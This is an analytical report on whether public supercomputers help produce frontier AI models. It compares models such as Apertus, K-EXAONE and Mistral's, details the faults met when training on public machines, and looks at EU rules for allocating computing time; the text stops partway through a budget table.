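LG's entry, K-EXAONE, did best. It has 236 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active, and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the compute used for Apertus. In LG's own tests, it was roughly level with gpt-oss-120b and the July 2025 reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. It scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which placed it among the better open-weight models of the time but far below GPT-5.2, which scored about 50.

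Epoch AI hasn't scored any Korean model, but it gives gpt-oss-120b 140.7 and that version of Qwen3 144.8. The first closed models to reach those scores were o1, in December 2024, and o3, in April 2025. If K-EXAONE was as good as the two models LG compared it with, it would have been about eight to 13 months behind. That would also put it around the threshold for a near-frontier model, which was o1's score of 142.7.

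That is far closer than Apertus, which was at least 30 months behind, and probably a little closer than Falcon-180B. But the estimate depends mainly on LG's own tests. It is also unclear how much credit the state deserves, because LG had been building EXAONE models with its own money since 2021 and already knew how to use the GPUs the government lent it.

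## Has any leading AI company started on public machines?

A public supercomputer could help a company reach the frontier even if no model trained on that machine got there. The company could use computing time on it, hire engineers who trained on it, or build on data and code produced with it. The best-known candidate is Mistral AI, the French start-up behind Mistral 7B. The company used an EU supercomputer in its first months.

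### What Mistral got from Leonardo

In the acknowledgements of *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) thank the operators of Leonardo, the EuroHPC machine in Bologna, "for their resources and help". They also thank CoreWeave, a commercial cloud company, for its round-the-clock help with "our cluster". They don't say how many hours they used on either machine or what for. Slides from CINECA, the Italian consortium that runs Leonardo, list Mistral 7B among the machine's language-model projects, with the date September 2023 and no other detail (Bassini, 2025, *The national infrastructure designed for Science and AI for innovation*).

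The phrase "our cluster" suggests that most of the training ran on CoreWeave's GPUs, but some of it could have run on Leonardo.

Even so, the public computing time could have saved Mistral only a small share of its funding. Mistral said the model took about 200,000 GPU-hours, which Smith (2023) valued at $400,000 to $450,000 at cloud prices in *The economics of trading equity for compute are not great*. BLOOM had taken more than five times as many hours, and all of Leonardo could supply 200,000 in about 15 hours. Even if the whole run had been on Leonardo, Mistral would have saved less than half a percent of the €105 million it had raised in its seed round. If Mistral needed proportionally as many trial runs as BigScience did, the saving would still be only about 1 percent.

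The dates also suggest that Leonardo did not play a decisive role. According to Mistral AI, its first employee started on 5 June 2023 and the seed round followed on 13 June, so investors committed the money before the company could have trained a model. The European Investment Fund (EIF), an EU body that backed the seed financing, attributes the investment to the backgrounds of the three founders, who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta.

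The main argument on the other side is that GPUs were scarce in 2023, so even a well-funded start-up might have had to wait for them. Mistral assembled its team, rebuilt its training software and released its model in about three months, according to Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023). Leonardo may have saved it a few weeks, but a delay that short would hardly have stopped a company with €105 million.

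### The engineers who came from BLOOM

Mistral's link to BigScience, the project that trained BLOOM, is stronger. The Mistral 7B paper lists 18 authors, three of whom (Teven Le Scao, Lucile Saulnier and Thomas Wang) had worked on BLOOM at Hugging Face and helped choose its design. Le Scao was the BLOOM paper's first author. The three had gained their experience on Jean Zay, and few people in Europe outside the big American companies' laboratories had that kind of experience in 2023.

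At least two of them, Le Scao and Saulnier, stayed at Mistral. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the 19 core contributors to the company's first reasoning model. Two other BigScience contributors, Daniel Hesslow and Julien Launay, worked on BLOOM's design and then on Abu Dhabi's Falcon.

But private laboratories had trained more of Mistral's early team. Arthur Mensch co-wrote DeepMind's Chinchilla study, and his co-founders Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Meta's first LLaMA models. At least six of the 18 authors had worked on Chinchilla or LLaMA, twice as many as had worked on BLOOM. An investor quoted by the EIF said the founders were among perhaps 150 people in the world with hands-on experience of language models at that scale. Without the BLOOM engineers, Mistral would probably have built its first models more slowly, but it would still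 have existed.

### How near Mistral came to the frontier

Mistral has had models near the frontier. This table uses Epoch AI's ECI scores, except for GPT-3.5, whose score comes from the extended index. "Score needed" is the score of the best model released at least twelve months earlier.

| Mistral model | Released | ECI | Score needed | Lag behind closed models | Points behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
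| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 111.8 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | About 18 months | 14 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 121.0 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | Just under 12 months | 5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 3 to 4 months | 2.5 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | 127.6 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 8 months | 12 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | 147.1 (o3) | 16 months | 19 |

Mistral Large passed narrowly, partly because it came out two weeks before GPT-4's first anniversary. It scored five points below GPT-4 on the index, although CoreWeave, which was selling Mistral its GPUs, wrote at the time that the model rivalled GPT-4.

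Mistral came closest with Large 2, although the 90 percent interval for its score, 122.6 to 129.2, corresponds to a lag of anywhere from one to 16 months. Medium 3 passed by a much wider margin. Medium 3.5 clearly failed, since even the top of its interval, 145.3, is below o3's score.

The company was therefore close to the frontier from early 2024 until at least May 2025. There is no sign that it trained any of those later models on a public machine. By the time it released Large 2, it had completed two more funding rounds, and it has since moved towards owning its hardware. The law firm Linklaters describes an $830 million loan for 13,800 Nvidia GB300 GPUs at a data centre near Paris, due to open in the second quarter of 2026. Leonardo has about as many GPUs, but they are much older, and the new cluster can do roughly eight times as much AI arithmetic.

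Governments have continued to support Mistral, but mostly with money. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, was one of the seven lenders. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion (Mistral AI, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*). Samsung led that round, and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). These investments are much larger than any plausible value of the company's computing time on Leonardo.

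### LAION's data and Jülich's GPUs

Public machines influenced image generation in a different way. LAION, a German nonprofit that began in 2021 as a largely volunteer effort, published lists of billions of web images with their captions. Its members included Jenia Jitsev of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. The group used JUWELS Booster to train open versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image.

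CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Training adjusts both so that an image's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The finished model can then sort photographs by picking the category name whose numbers are closest to the photograph's, even for categories it was never specifically trained on.

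One of the models LAION trained at Jülich correctly classified 75.3 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size had scored 75.5 percent. LAION released its version in September 2022, about 20 months after OpenAI announced CLIP. By then, Google had reported scores above 85 percent for models it kept private. LAION's best model scored 78 percent, but LAION trained it on a commercial cluster from the London start-up Stability AI.

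Stability AI became famous in August 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The method came from a university group in Munich, the training images came from LAION's collection, and Amazon supplied the GPUs. The first version used OpenAI's CLIP to interpret the user's text, and the second used the LAION model trained on Stability's cluster, so neither version used the model trained at Jülich. Several researchers who developed the method later founded Black Forest Labs, now a leading developer of image generators.

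Stable Diffusion depended heavily on LAION's data, since no other public collection of captioned images was nearly as large. A well-funded company could have assembled one from the same web archive, as OpenAI and Google had done privately, but it would have taken longer. Stable Diffusion is the clearest case of a company building on published work from a group that used a public supercomputer. However, LAION's dataset didn't depend on months of GPU time at Jülich, and Stability helped pay for LAION's work. Image generators also aren't general-purpose models, so neither company counts as a near-frontier developer here.

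### The start-ups from Tsinghua

The strongest companies with roots in public research are Chinese. Zhipu AI grew out of a research group at Tsinghua, a public university in Beijing. Jie Tang, a professor there, co-founded the company and led work on Wu Dao, the Beijing Academy's giant model of 2021. Zhilin Yang, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023, studied under Tang and reportedly worked on Wu Dao too.

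Moonshot and Zhipu are both now near the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has an ECI score of 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first closed model to reach that level, in March, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scores 152.0 and was about seven months behind. The threshold for near-frontier is 147.5, the score of OpenAI's o3-pro, and even the low ends of both models' intervals are above it.

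It is harder to say how much of this came from public computers. Tang and the GLM-130B paper's first author, Aohan Zeng, both seem to have worked on BaGuaLu, the system that ran on the entire new Sunway supercomputer. That would have taught them a lot about spreading a model across a very large machine. But Sunway's processors and software are quite unlike Nvidia's, so only part of that experience would carry over to the GPUs Zhipu used later.

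By 2022 Zhipu was also helping Tsinghua. It seems to have supplied the GPUs for their joint project, GLM-130B. Yang had experience with private machines too. After Tsinghua he earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and XLNet, the language model he became known for, was trained on Google's chips.

Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy gave these founders colleagues, reputations and early practice with large models. This is good evidence that public research can help produce leading developers, but much weaker evidence that public supercomputers can, because a strong university group with rented GPUs might have trained the same people.

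### What EuroHPC has given companies

The EU has since made company access to its machines a policy. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that European AI start-ups could use EuroHPC's supercomputers for free (The Economist, *Europe wants startups to do AI with supercomputers*, 2024). Mistral released its first model that same month, so it must have gained access to Leonardo under an earlier arrangement, probably as a pilot user.

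The first large award came through a competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, which four companies won out of 94 proposals. The Next Web (2024) reports that they shared €1 million and 8.8 million GPU hours on LUMI and Leonardo, to be used within twelve months. That is about 2.2 million hours each, eleven times what it took to train Mistral 7B. On A100s at BigScience's efficiency, one winner's share would yield about 8 × 10²³ operations, twice the total used to train BLOOM.

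The four winners did different things with it:

| Company | Country | Main result or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tilde | Latvia | TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages |
| Lingua Custodia, now Dragon LLM | France | Dragon, a new model architecture |
| Multiverse Computing | Spain | Known mainly for compressing other developers' models |
| Textgain | Belgium | Planned a model for analysing hate speech |

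The European Commission says in *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* that Dragon matches the quality of leading models with a third of the computing power. The Commission funded the work, and Dragon has no ECI score to check the claim against. "Leading models" more likely means models of similar size than frontier models, because a small company that had overtaken Anthropic and OpenAI would have attracted attention.

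None of the winners became a near-frontier developer. They had far more public computing time than Mistral 7B needed, but only €250,000 each in prize money. Most wanted to build specialised products anyway. Their record suggests that a few million GPU-hours are not enough to turn a small language-technology company into a rival of OpenAI. It doesn't show what a team like Mistral's would have done with the same award and no other money.

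Other companies have used the same machines. Bassini's list for Leonardo also includes two 2024 models, Modello Italia from the Italian company iGenius and Velvet from Almawave. Silo AI, which co-developed Poro on LUMI, told Sifted that training there had been extremely expensive because LUMI doesn't have Nvidia chips. LUMI's GPUs come from AMD, which bought Silo AI in 2024 for about $665 million. Experience of training large models on AMD hardware was rare, so the work on LUMI could well have made Silo AI more attractive to AMD.

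In January 2024 the European Commission proposed the AI Factories, with privileged access for start-ups. EuroHPC JU (2023) describes a separate call for a support centre to help AI developers use public supercomputers. But AI Factory allocations are not reserved for companies. One large award, described in OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt*, went toward producing the translated text that OpenEuroLLM later used to train Prelude.

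### Would these companies have got there anyway?

Showing that a company needed public compute requires knowing what it did with the computing time and what else it could have used. The most convincing case would be a start-up that had little money and no commercial GPUs, trained a model on a public machine, and then raised its first large investment because of that model. Job logs could confirm the dates and computing hours, and investors' documents could show why they invested.

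Mistral received its investment before it had a model, so the model can't have attracted that investment. Zhipu and Moonshot may have benefited from people who learned to train models on public machines, but nobody seems to have published a record showing that this experience was decisive for either company. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund with its own GPUs, came close to the frontier at about the same time as those two, so a Chinese company evidently didn't need to start on a public machine.

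The missing evidence for Stability AI concerns data. It would have to show that, without LAION, no company would have built a comparable collection within a year or so, and that LAION couldn't have built its collection without Jülich. The first claim is plausible, but the second is doubtful.

The Grand Challenge could provide better evidence than any of these histories. Ninety proposals lost, and some presumably came close to winning. If the EU published the judges' scores, researchers could compare the models that winners and narrow losers went on to release, and the money they raised. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should have been similar in quality, so a lasting difference between them would be a reasonable measure of the computing time's effect. Four winners are too few for a firm answer, but the AI Factory calls could produce many more cases if EuroHPC keeps records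 of rejected applicants.

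## What goes wrong technically when a public supercomputer trains a large model?

Several teams have spent months getting a supercomputer designed for scientific simulation to train a language model reliably. The best-documented case is Apertus, which was trained on Alps. Technical problems caused long delays, but they account for only a small part of the gap between Apertus and the frontier.

### Why one job across thousands of chips is fragile

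A shared scientific machine normally runs many jobs at once, so a broken chip ruins only one of them. Some simulations, such as weather models, need their processors to stay synchronized, as training a large model does, but few occupy thousands of GPUs for months.

In each training step, the chips process different pieces of text, calculate how the parameters should change, and combine their results before the next step begins. At full scale, a step of Apertus's training covered 16.8 million tokens on 4,096 chips and took just under six seconds. Because the chips had to wait for one another, a single slow chip delayed all the others, and a single failed chip stopped the run.

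Companies have the same problem. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78 percent of the unplanned ones. Meta had automated recovery so thoroughly that only three interruptions required significant manual intervention.

Large jobs also turn rare software faults into near certainties. Coles and colleagues found a bug on Alps that made two programs on the same node (a computer with four GPUs) occasionally pick the same network port, which crashed the job. If each node has a probability p of hitting a fault, the chance that at least one of n nodes hits it is:

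1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The bug had about a 0.6 percent chance of appearing at small scale, so a test on a few nodes would almost never have revealed it. On 256 nodes, the formula gives a 79 percent chance, close to the 78 percent that Coles and colleagues report.

### Five faults on Alps

The most visible problem in the early Apertus runs was uneven speed. Runs with identical settings processed very different numbers of tokens per second, and one major cause was the shared disk system, where other users' jobs competed for access. Training reads many small pieces of text and program files at unpredictable moments, but it saves its progress in a few huge files. The engineers therefore moved the 63 terabytes of training text to fast solid-state storage and left the huge files on hard disks, which made speed much steadier. Some of the unevenness returned when the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model,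 because a smaller model processes text faster and so reads from storage more heavily.

A subtler network fault slowed communication between chips as the team added nodes. The engineers eventually traced it to libfabric, the software that passes messages to the network. Libfabric was sending certain small control requests in the default traffic class, so they waited behind bulk data when the network was congested. The engineers changed it to use the right class, and libfabric's developers have included the fix since version 2.2. Meta had similarly given small control messages a higher priority for Llama 3.

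Nodes also crashed frequently during long jobs. The cause was a bug in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It was a race condition, which causes a failure only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. Kernel developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel the centre had validated for Alps in 2025 still contained the bug. The engineers worked around it by putting a corrected version of the faulty function into Nvidia's driver. A centre that serves many sciences has good reasons to be slow in replacing its operating system, so this fault is probably more closely tied than the others to Alps being a general-purpose machine.

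Some chips ran out of memory at irregular times. On the GH200, the processor and the GPU share one memory system, and Linux caches recently read files wherever there is free space, which sometimes included the GPU's memory. A defect then stopped Linux from clearing these files when the model needed the space. The engineers emptied the caches before each job and rejected any node with less than 90 percent of its GPU memory available. The caches could still refill during a long job, until a later Nvidia driver fixed the defect.

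The last of the five faults stopped jobs from starting. Nvidia's software compiles some GPU programs when a job begins, and the compiler occasionally crashed. With thousands of chips starting together, at least one crash was almost certain. The engineers built a software package with a newer compiler and later switched to an Nvidia release that included the fix.

Besides making repairs, they merged many small exchanges between chips into fewer large ones. They also shifted electrical power from the GPUs' memory to their processing cores, because the cores limit the speed of this kind of training.

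After all this, the 70-billion-parameter model trained at about 723 tokens per second per GPU on 4,096 GPUs. Its strong-scaling efficiency, measured by adding GPUs while keeping the amount of text per step fixed, was roughly 80 percent. Going from 32 GPUs to 4,096, or 128 times as many, made training about 102 times as fast.

To convert the speed into a share of what the hardware could do, one needs the number of operations per token. The figures in *Apertus* give:

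6.74 × 10²⁴ operations ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 4.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token

723 tokens per second × 4.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) lists a theoretical peak for Alps that comes to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, so Apertus reached about 33 percent of peak.

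Tests by Raffi and colleagues also suggest that such a network allows about 80 percent scaling. They imitated the communication of several kinds of training on Alps, Leonardo, LUMI and Jupiter, using up to about 2,400 GPUs in the sections they reserved. The methods suited to large models typically kept 80 to 95 percent efficiency, but this fell to around 75 percent on Jupiter when jobs were spread across most of the machine. The tests replaced the arithmetic with timed pauses, so they are a better guide to the networks than to the speed of a real run.

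### Saving work and starting again

Engineers protect a training run against failures by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimizer's records from which training can resume. On Jean Zay, BigScience saved a 2.3-terabyte checkpoint of BLOOM every three hours, so a crash erased an hour and a half of training on average. One or two GPUs failed each week, so repeating lost work took only 1 or 2 percent of the time. A few other faults, including a deadlock in the training software and full disks, stopped the run for five to ten hours each. According to Hugging Face, BigScience had allowed for such downtime when it chose the model's size, and training finished on schedule.

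Jean Zay's chips weren't unusually unreliable either. At the failure rate Meta reports for Llama 3, BigScience would have lost slightly less than one chip a week.

BigScience had more trouble before the run than during it. The team spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter trial that kept failing, largely because of FP16, a number format that can't hold values above about 65,500. Even 300 × 300 is too big. The A100 supports another format, BF16, which covers a far wider range at lower precision. But the team had to write new software to use it, and got access to the A100s only at the last moment. Other faults made the program hang, but only when it ran on all 48 nodes. Hugging Face describes the two months before training as the most difficult part of the project.

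Saving more often reduces the work lost in a crash but adds interruptions. The Apertus team balanced the two with the Young–Daly formula, which in its simplest form is:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving a checkpoint takes ten seconds and the run fails every six hours, for example, the best interval between saves is about 11 minutes. Apertus's checkpoints took a few seconds to save, and failures came every few hours. The team saved every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. In the example, a 24-minute interval would raise the share of time lost to saving and redoing work only from about 3 to 4 percent.

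Teuken's developers had a harder time finding out why their runs stopped. At Jülich, network adapters briefly lost their connections, mainly in large jobs. A race condition in the training software also crashed runs, seemingly at random, and the two problems were hard to tell apart. Penke and colleagues report that staff fitted the network cables with ferrite beads, which suppress electrical interference, and made the software wait longer for a reply. Using fewer processor cores to load data made the software crashes less common.

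The Teuken project gained far more speed by switching from the code used to train BLOOM to Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The switch cut the time per training step by 75 percent, so the same GPUs could do about four times as much training in an hour.

### Moving the software to AMD chips

LUMI and Frontier use AMD's MI250X GPUs, but developers had written most training software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which doesn't run on AMD hardware.

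*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) describes the conversion at Oak Ridge. The team translated the CUDA code into AMD's equivalent, HIP, with an automatic tool. Some components normally compile during a run, which didn't work on AMD's system, so the team compiled them in advance. It also had to change how the program set up communication between nodes. It worked with AMD to obtain versions of essential Nvidia libraries, and adapted FlashAttention, a faster method for the step that compares tokens with one another. FlashAttention made training up to 30 percent faster.

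A Finnish group did similar work on LUMI. *FinGPT* (2023) reports adapting BLOOM's training code, including its CUDA components, and running it on up to 1,536 GPUs, counting each MI250X as two because software treats its two processors as separate GPUs. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, on the group's later model, describes the time spent on communication as minimal, so the network did not slow training much. The two runs in *OLMo* had shown that the AMD chips didn't make the models worse.

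Software that ran on AMD chips could still be slow. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) tested ways of dividing a model among Frontier's GPUs. A method that reduced traffic between nodes was up to 40.5 percent faster than a common one, and a version designed around Frontier's internal connections was up to 70.7 percent faster still. If both gains apply to the same case, the common method ran at less than half the speed of the fastest one. The tests used models with 10 and 20 billion parameters on at most 192 MI250X cards, so the gains might differ in a much larger run.

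### Why Oak Ridge has no trillion-parameter model

The converted software made it possible to try a model with a trillion parameters on Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer in the world. Dash and colleagues say they were looking for efficient ways to train and never intended to finish a model, though the size suggests an attempt to build something on the scale of GPT-4.

A trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory during training, and each of Frontier's GPUs (counting two per card) has 64 gigabytes. The team spread one copy of the model over 512 GPUs and timed ten training steps. Training ran at 32 percent of theoretical peak speed, compared with 38 percent for a 22-billion-parameter model. The team then ran several copies side by side on up to 3,072 GPUs, about 4 percent of the machine, with 87 percent strong-scaling efficiency.

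According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier could fuel the next generation of AI for open science*, the training lasted a few hours and covered about 100 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of what a full run would need. That implies a full run of only a trillion tokens, or one per parameter. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20, the model would need:

6 × 1 trillion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

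At the measured speed, 3,072 GPUs would take about 20 years to perform that many operations. All of Frontier would take about ten months, if efficiency didn't drop and no one else used the machine.

Using the whole machine could also make each training step too large. Dash and colleagues found that GPUs worked much faster when each had at least one text sample to process per step. With samples of 2,048 tokens, all 75,264 GPUs would need about 154 million tokens per step. The largest step they knew of in an open language model was 16 million tokens, and they warned that much larger steps could stop the model from learning properly.

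The trillion-parameter test on Frontier showed that a public machine with AMD chips could run the calculation at a reasonable speed for a few hours. The test didn't measure what such a model could do, because the model had barely started to learn. Researchers have also used Frontier to train much smaller language models for science, such as the MatGPT models in *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024).

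Feiyi Wang, one of the researchers, called the efficiency "decent but not decent enough", because about 70 percent of the computing power went unused. The best private runs also leave more than half of theirs unused.

### How much the faults cost

The table compares these speeds with those of private runs. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates the figure for the first LLaMA from the speed Meta reported. *MLSYSIM* (2026) gives the figure for PaLM.

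| Training run | Hardware | Chips | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Private | 2,048 A100s | 49% |
| PaLM | Private | 6,144 Google TPU v4s | 46% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Private | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| Apertus-70B | Alps | 4,096 GH200s | 33% |
| BLOOM | Jean Zay | 384 A100s | 32% |
| Trillion-parameter test | Frontier | Up to 3,072 AMD GPUs | 32% |

The BLOOM figure is an average over the whole run and probably includes most of the stoppages, while the other figures describe speed during training. So BLOOM's speed when nothing was broken was somewhat higher than the table suggests.

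Llama 3.1-405B is the best comparison for Apertus because the H100 chips it was trained on have almost the same peak speed as the GH200s used for Apertus. Meta got about 1.2 times as much work per second from each of its 16,384 chips as the Swiss team got from each of its 4,096. Once the engineers had fixed the main faults, the public machine was not far behind the private one per chip while it was running.

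Stoppages made a bigger difference. At 723 tokens per second per GPU, 4,096 GPUs would process Apertus's 15 trillion tokens in about 59 days. The team estimated that a repeat run, with the faults already fixed, would take 90 days, which implies losing about a third of the time. Meta lost less than 10 percent. Checkpoints alone can't account for such a large loss, and slow restarts and waiting for healthy nodes probably contribute.

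Meta got about 1.7 times as much training out of each chip per day as the Swiss team did on Alps, counting both speed and stoppages. At Meta's rate, Apertus's 90 days of training would have yielded about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 17 percent of GPT-5's estimated compute instead of 10 percent. Even if all 4,096 chips had run at their theoretical peak for 90 days without failure, which no one achieves, the total would have been about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, half of the GPT-5 estimate. The Swiss team would have needed more chips or more months to match it.

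The faults also can't directly explain why Apertus was weaker than Llama 3.1-70B, which had the same training compute. A slow disk slows training but doesn't change what the model learns from each token. One software bug destabilised training at large scale and could have harmed learning, but the team removed it.

Engineering trouble probably did more harm by using up time. The core of the Apertus campaign, from data preparation to release, took about eight months. At the recent pace of the frontier, a model falls a little over one point further behind on Epoch AI's index with each month of delay. Saving even four months would therefore have gained Apertus only about five points, when it was 30 to 42 months behind the frontier.

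Lost time can also mean fewer experiments. With a smoother start on Alps, the Apertus team might have had time to test other learning rates on the larger model, and a better rate could have improved the model more than any increase in chip speed.

Reinforcement learning, which the first Apertus lacked, put still more strain on the system. It requires several copies of the model to write answers while training continues, and the available software had rarely been used on large supercomputers. By default, every GPU loaded its own copy of the 150-gigabyte model from the shared disks, which thousands of GPUs could not do at once. The engineers changed the software to read the model once and pass it to the other GPUs over the network. Even a small correction could require rebuilding the software package, which could take eight to ten hours.

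## How do money, staffing and allocation rules hold public projects back?

Better engineering could have got about 1.7 times as much computing out of each chip that trained Apertus, but the project would have gained more from having the whole Alps supercomputer to itself.

### What all of Alps could have done

Coles and colleagues report that the production run for the 70-billion-parameter model took about three months and just over 6 million GPU-hours. In 90 days, Alps can supply almost four times as many:

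10,752 chips × 90 days × 24 hours ≈ 23 million GPU-hours

At the measured speed of 723 tokens per second, and 6 × 70 billion operations per token, the whole machine would have performed:

723 × 4.2 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip

3.0 × 10¹⁴ × 10,752 chips × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4 but only about one eighteenth of the estimate for Grok 3. It is an upper limit, because it assumes that nothing breaks and that efficiency doesn't fall as the run grows.

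The table splits Apertus's compute gap into factors that multiply together. It uses the team's estimate that a repeat run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips.

| Cause | Gap with Grok 3 | Gap with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Other users had the rest of Alps | 2.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Failures and restarts | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| All of Alps could not do enough in 90 days | 18 times | 2.6 times |
| Total | 73 times | About 10 times |

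The size of the machine accounts for most of the gap with Grok 3, but sharing the machine matters as much as its size in the gap with GPT-5, the better model.

Alps may even be big enough to train some of the frontier models of 2026. Most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training, according to backslashN. Kaplan wrote that many of Anthropic's models took "considerably less". At Apertus's speed, all of Alps would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations.

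CSCS would have had to turn away nearly everyone else to give one team that much time. During the Apertus runs, the machine-learning platform had about 1,500 nodes, or 6,000 chips, according to *Apertus*. At times other high-priority work took up most of Alps, and the centre could guarantee Apertus only a minimum rate of progress. Coles and colleagues mention competition from work connected with the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award.

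### How teams get computing time

The Apertus team still had unusually good access to computing time. CSCS was a partner in the project and set up a separate queue for its large jobs, with spare nodes in case of failures. Most other European teams have to compete for time on EuroHPC's machines. Under the quickest route, described in EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, start-ups and small companies get approval within four working days, but for at most 50,000 GPU-hours. That is far too little for a large model, and less than 1 percent of what Apertus's main run used. The Large Scale route in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* covers bigger AI projects for up to a year.

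EuroHPC also has a route called Extreme Scale for very large allocations. According to slides posted by the ADR Association (2025), it has two application deadlines a year and a six-month peer review, so a team that just misses a deadline could wait a year for a decision. The frontier has recently gained about 14 ECI points a year. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open* lists a deadline of 19 October 2026, which would mean a decision around April 2027.

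Teams can prepare data while they wait, and review takes only one month on a separate route for scientific AI projects. But allocations on that route last six months, which is shorter than the eight months that the core of the Apertus campaign took.

Awards also limit how much computing time a project can use. A copy of EuroHPC's call text on the funding site Granted AI gives an example of a project limited to 339,000 GPU-hours a month on MareNostrum 5. That is about 460 GPUs running nonstop, or roughly a tenth of the machine. If those GPUs ran as fast as the ones that trained Apertus, a year at this limit would provide about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 70 percent of what Apertus used.

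When demand for one machine is too high, EuroHPC JU recommends that applicants choose another. Switching may be easy for a small project, but a team with software built for Nvidia chips would have to convert it before moving to LUMI.

In 2026 the EU tried concentrating more computing time on a single project. Its Frontier AI Grand Challenge asked for a model with the capacity of at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform the best existing systems. EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winner up to 2.5 percent of its total computing capacity for a year. The four largest EuroHPC machines together have roughly the theoretical AI speed of 37,000 H100s, so the prize was equivalent to about 900 H100s. At Apertus's efficiency, 900 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, 13 percent of the estimate for GPT-5.

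Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* says that a private company had to lead each bid, which ruled out universities as leaders, and that applicants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters. The European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA.

Time limits on individual jobs matter much less than the size of a compute award. CSCS raised its limit to 48 hours for Apertus. The jobs saved their progress and restarted automatically, as Teuken's had. If each restart took half an hour, restarts would have taken up about 1 percent of the run.

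### Computers that are old when they open

Governments also take a long time to buy computers. In September 2024, EuroHPC JU (2024) opened calls for AI Factories, including new AI supercomputers, with EU funding normally limited to €200 million per machine. The new systems were due to launch in mid to late 2026, about two years later, according to slides from the Austrian computing centre VSC. In 2024, xAI got its first 100,000 H100s running in about four months.

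Nvidia has brought out a new generation of AI chips roughly every two years, so a public machine can be a generation behind on the day it opens. It then has to stay in service for years. OpenEuroLLM released Prelude in December 2026 after training it on Leonardo's A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. The same number of GPU-hours on GH200s would have provided two to three times as much compute.

Old chips can't explain Apertus's results, because the Alps supercomputer had chips of the same generation as those xAI used for Grok 3.

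### Too little money for failed experiments

A company spends most of its research compute on work other than the final training run of the model it releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). Final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending, 22.6 percent of MiniMax's and 12.3 percent of Zhipu's. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

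If Apertus's 6 million GPU-hours were a similar share of a research programme's compute, the whole programme would need between 27 million and 63 million GPU-hours, or 28 to 66 percent of what Alps can supply in a year. The shares are uncertain, especially MiniMax's, which depends on a rough estimate for one video model. But even the low figure is far more than most public projects could request.

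BigScience's final training run produced 37 percent of the emissions from its work on the Jean Zay supercomputer. If emissions are roughly proportional to computing time, the project used less than two GPU-hours on trials for every one on the final model. By comparison, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar on final training runs.

A shortage of trials can be expensive later, as Apertus's low learning rate and LLM-jp's failed run both suggest.

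Public projects have little room for such mistakes, as the budgets below show. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total, according to Epoch AI. About half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the last row is based on that share.

| Developer | Period | What the amount covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | Three years from 2025 | Project budget | €37.4 million |
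| Soofi | From 2025 | Government grant | Probably about €20 million |
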